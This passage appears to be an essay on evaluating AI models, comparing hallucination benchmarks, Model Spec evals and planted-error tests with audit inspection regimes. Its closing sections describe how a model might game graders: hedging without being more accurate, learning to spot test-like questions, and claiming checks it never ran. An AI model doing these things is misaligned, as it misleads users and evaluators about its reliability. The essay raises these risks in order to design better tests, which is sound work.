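Kalai and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the popular tests gave models no reason to admit ignorance. At least one prominent ranking now gives them a reason. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination for 5. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guessed instead of admitting ignorance, it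 would gain 4 points of accuracy, worth 0.4 on the index, but lose all 5 points for avoiding hallucination.

These benchmarks mostly treat a response as either an answer or a refusal. They show little about whether a model can give a useful answer and flag its one weak part, as the owner would want for the van.

### Testing models against the Model Spec

OpenAI's test of its own guidance covers more kinds of behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 specific points in the Model Spec. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. The prompts are mostly simple everyday requests, and there are fewer than three per point on average, too few to show how well a model follows any one point. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance.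 The results also predate the October revision of the Spec.

GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, scoring each from 1 to 7. A response counted as compliant if the median of five scores was 6 or 7. A model that grades its own answers faces a self-review threat, and GPT-5 Thinking came first. The grading may still have been unbiased, because OpenAI gave the grader a short marking guide for each prompt and checked the guides against responses that people had labelled. Regrading the same responses with another company's model would be a cheap way to check for bias.

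### Planted errors and paired cases

A tester who plants the errors, as Song did, knows where they are. But scoring a model only on how many planted errors it finds would reward a model that flags everything, so the tester also needs sound cases that closely resemble the flawed ones.

One version of the van case could include the current tax rule and the other an expired rule, with everything else identical. The assistant would pass only if it flagged the expired rule and left the current one alone. If Assistants A and B kept their earlier rates and flagged each version independently, A would pass about 68 per cent of pairs (0.75 × 0.902) and B about 42 per cent, although B catches nearly every flaw. An assistant that flagged everything would pass none. A third version with a trivial flaw, such as a misspelt street name, would test whether the assistant can tell which errors matter.

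Several recent tests use related designs. According to *EARS*, the RefusalBench benchmark makes controlled changes to answerable questions. *Twin Worlds* (2026) tests whether a model's answers stay consistent with the evidence it received. One test in a decision index from Artificial Analysis moves or rewords the options, or negates the question, and checks whether the model's decision holds. The pressure test of simulated auditors adds a useful variation in which the user objects, with or without new evidence.

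*EARS* points out that altered questions may not resemble what users really ask. Planted errors also tend to be tidier than a model's own mistakes. A developer can reduce this problem by pairing each error that users have reported with a corrected version.

### What audit inspectors find

Regulators test auditors too, mainly by reading their files. In the United States, PCAOB inspectors report the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion. At the Big Four, this deficiency rate was 26 per cent in the 2023 inspections, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives 2025 rates of 5 per cent for Deloitte and EY, 9 for PwC and 13 for KPMG, and, for the next two firms, 33 for Grant Thornton and 34 for BDO. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage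 Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors in a separate programme found faults in 66 per cent of audits of brokerage firms.

British inspectors grade whole audits on a scale instead. In the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, 79 per cent of 116 inspected audits were good or needed only limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Three needed significant improvements, down from ten. The share that were good or needed only limited improvements was 83 per cent at the six largest firms and 46 per cent at the others, where the FRC inspected only 13 audits. The remaining 21 per cent isn't comparable with the American 8 per cent because the two regulators define failure differently.

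The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* points out, on behalf of the profession, that a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. PCAOB inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see the auditor's records and what the company has published but have no direct access to its managers or books. They also read only part of each file. The workshop's auditor could have rung the haulage firm, learned the right delivery date and forgotten to write it down. An inspector would then see missing evidence, even though the accounts were correct.

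Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), 48 of 64 audits were risk-based selections and 12 were random. All three deficient audits came from the risk-based group. Finding no problems in 12 random audits would not be surprising even if a fifth of all the firm's audits were deficient. A developer testing an assistant needs hard cases to find weaknesses and random cases to estimate how common those weaknesses are.

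The fall from 20 to 8 per cent is almost certainly not due to chance. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of random variation producing it at 1 in 14,000. The article suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient after the SEC replaced most of its board and cut its budget, and that firms may have persuaded the board to drop some findings. It describes this as speculation about a confidential process. The PCAOB cautions that results may not be comparable between years, because inspectors look at a different mix of audits. Nobody outside the process can tell how much of the change comes from better audits, different selections or more lenient inspectors. If an AI developer changes its model, test questions and grader at once, its results are just as hard to interpret. It could avoid this by keeping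 some old answers and having each new grader mark them again.

### When checking becomes paperwork

The British accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known criticism of such checking in *The Audit Society* (1997). Inspecting work directly is expensive, so auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems for controlling the work. The organisation learns to produce the records auditors want to see, which can improve while the work stays the same. Outsiders feel reassured anyway, which is why Power described many of these checks as rituals.

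The FRC's review gives this criticism some support. The regulator now puts more emphasis on each firm's quality management system, and most of the largest firms are strengthening theirs. But the FRC concedes that better systems don't yet always lead to consistently good audits. Firms said the causes of poor work included too little challenge and too much reliance on the previous year's work.

The reply to Power is that outsiders can't check work that leaves no record, and that a good system can prevent errors no inspector would reach. The FRC also insists that firms should not treat the system as a set of procedures to document, and it still inspects individual audits for direct evidence of quality. This answers the criticism only if those inspections examine the auditor's judgment as well as the paperwork. In the workshop audit, an inspector would have to ask whether the haulage firm's receipt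 settled the delivery date, and not just check that the file contained a signed form.

An AI model could learn the same kind of empty compliance faster than an audit firm. Researchers often use another model to judge whether a response counts as an abstention. The judge in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) accepts "I am not sure" as an example of one. Under the judge's instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), the answer's accuracy does not affect the label. This is a reasonable way to sort responses, but using it to reward them is risky, because a model rewarded for the label alone could say "I'm not sure" and then give a wrong dose of fever syrup as confidently as before.

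Adding answerable questions, as AbstentionBench does, penalises indiscriminate hedging. But a model could still learn which questions look like tests. If most of the unanswerable questions in training were sums with a missing number, it might learn to doubt short sums but not notice when a question relies on an expired tax rule. It could also write "I checked this against the current rule" without looking up the rule, because graders like such sentences.

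To catch this, a tester can compare the checks the assistant says it made with the log of what it opened and ran, and give credit only when a flag names the real problem. Suppose an assistant adds "please verify the tax treatment" to 100 answers about vans, 50 of which rely on the expired rule. It would get credit for catching all 50 errors if any warning counted, but for none if the warning had to mention the expired rule. Once such cases appear in training, the assistant can recognise them more easily, so the tester has to hold some back and keep writing new ones.
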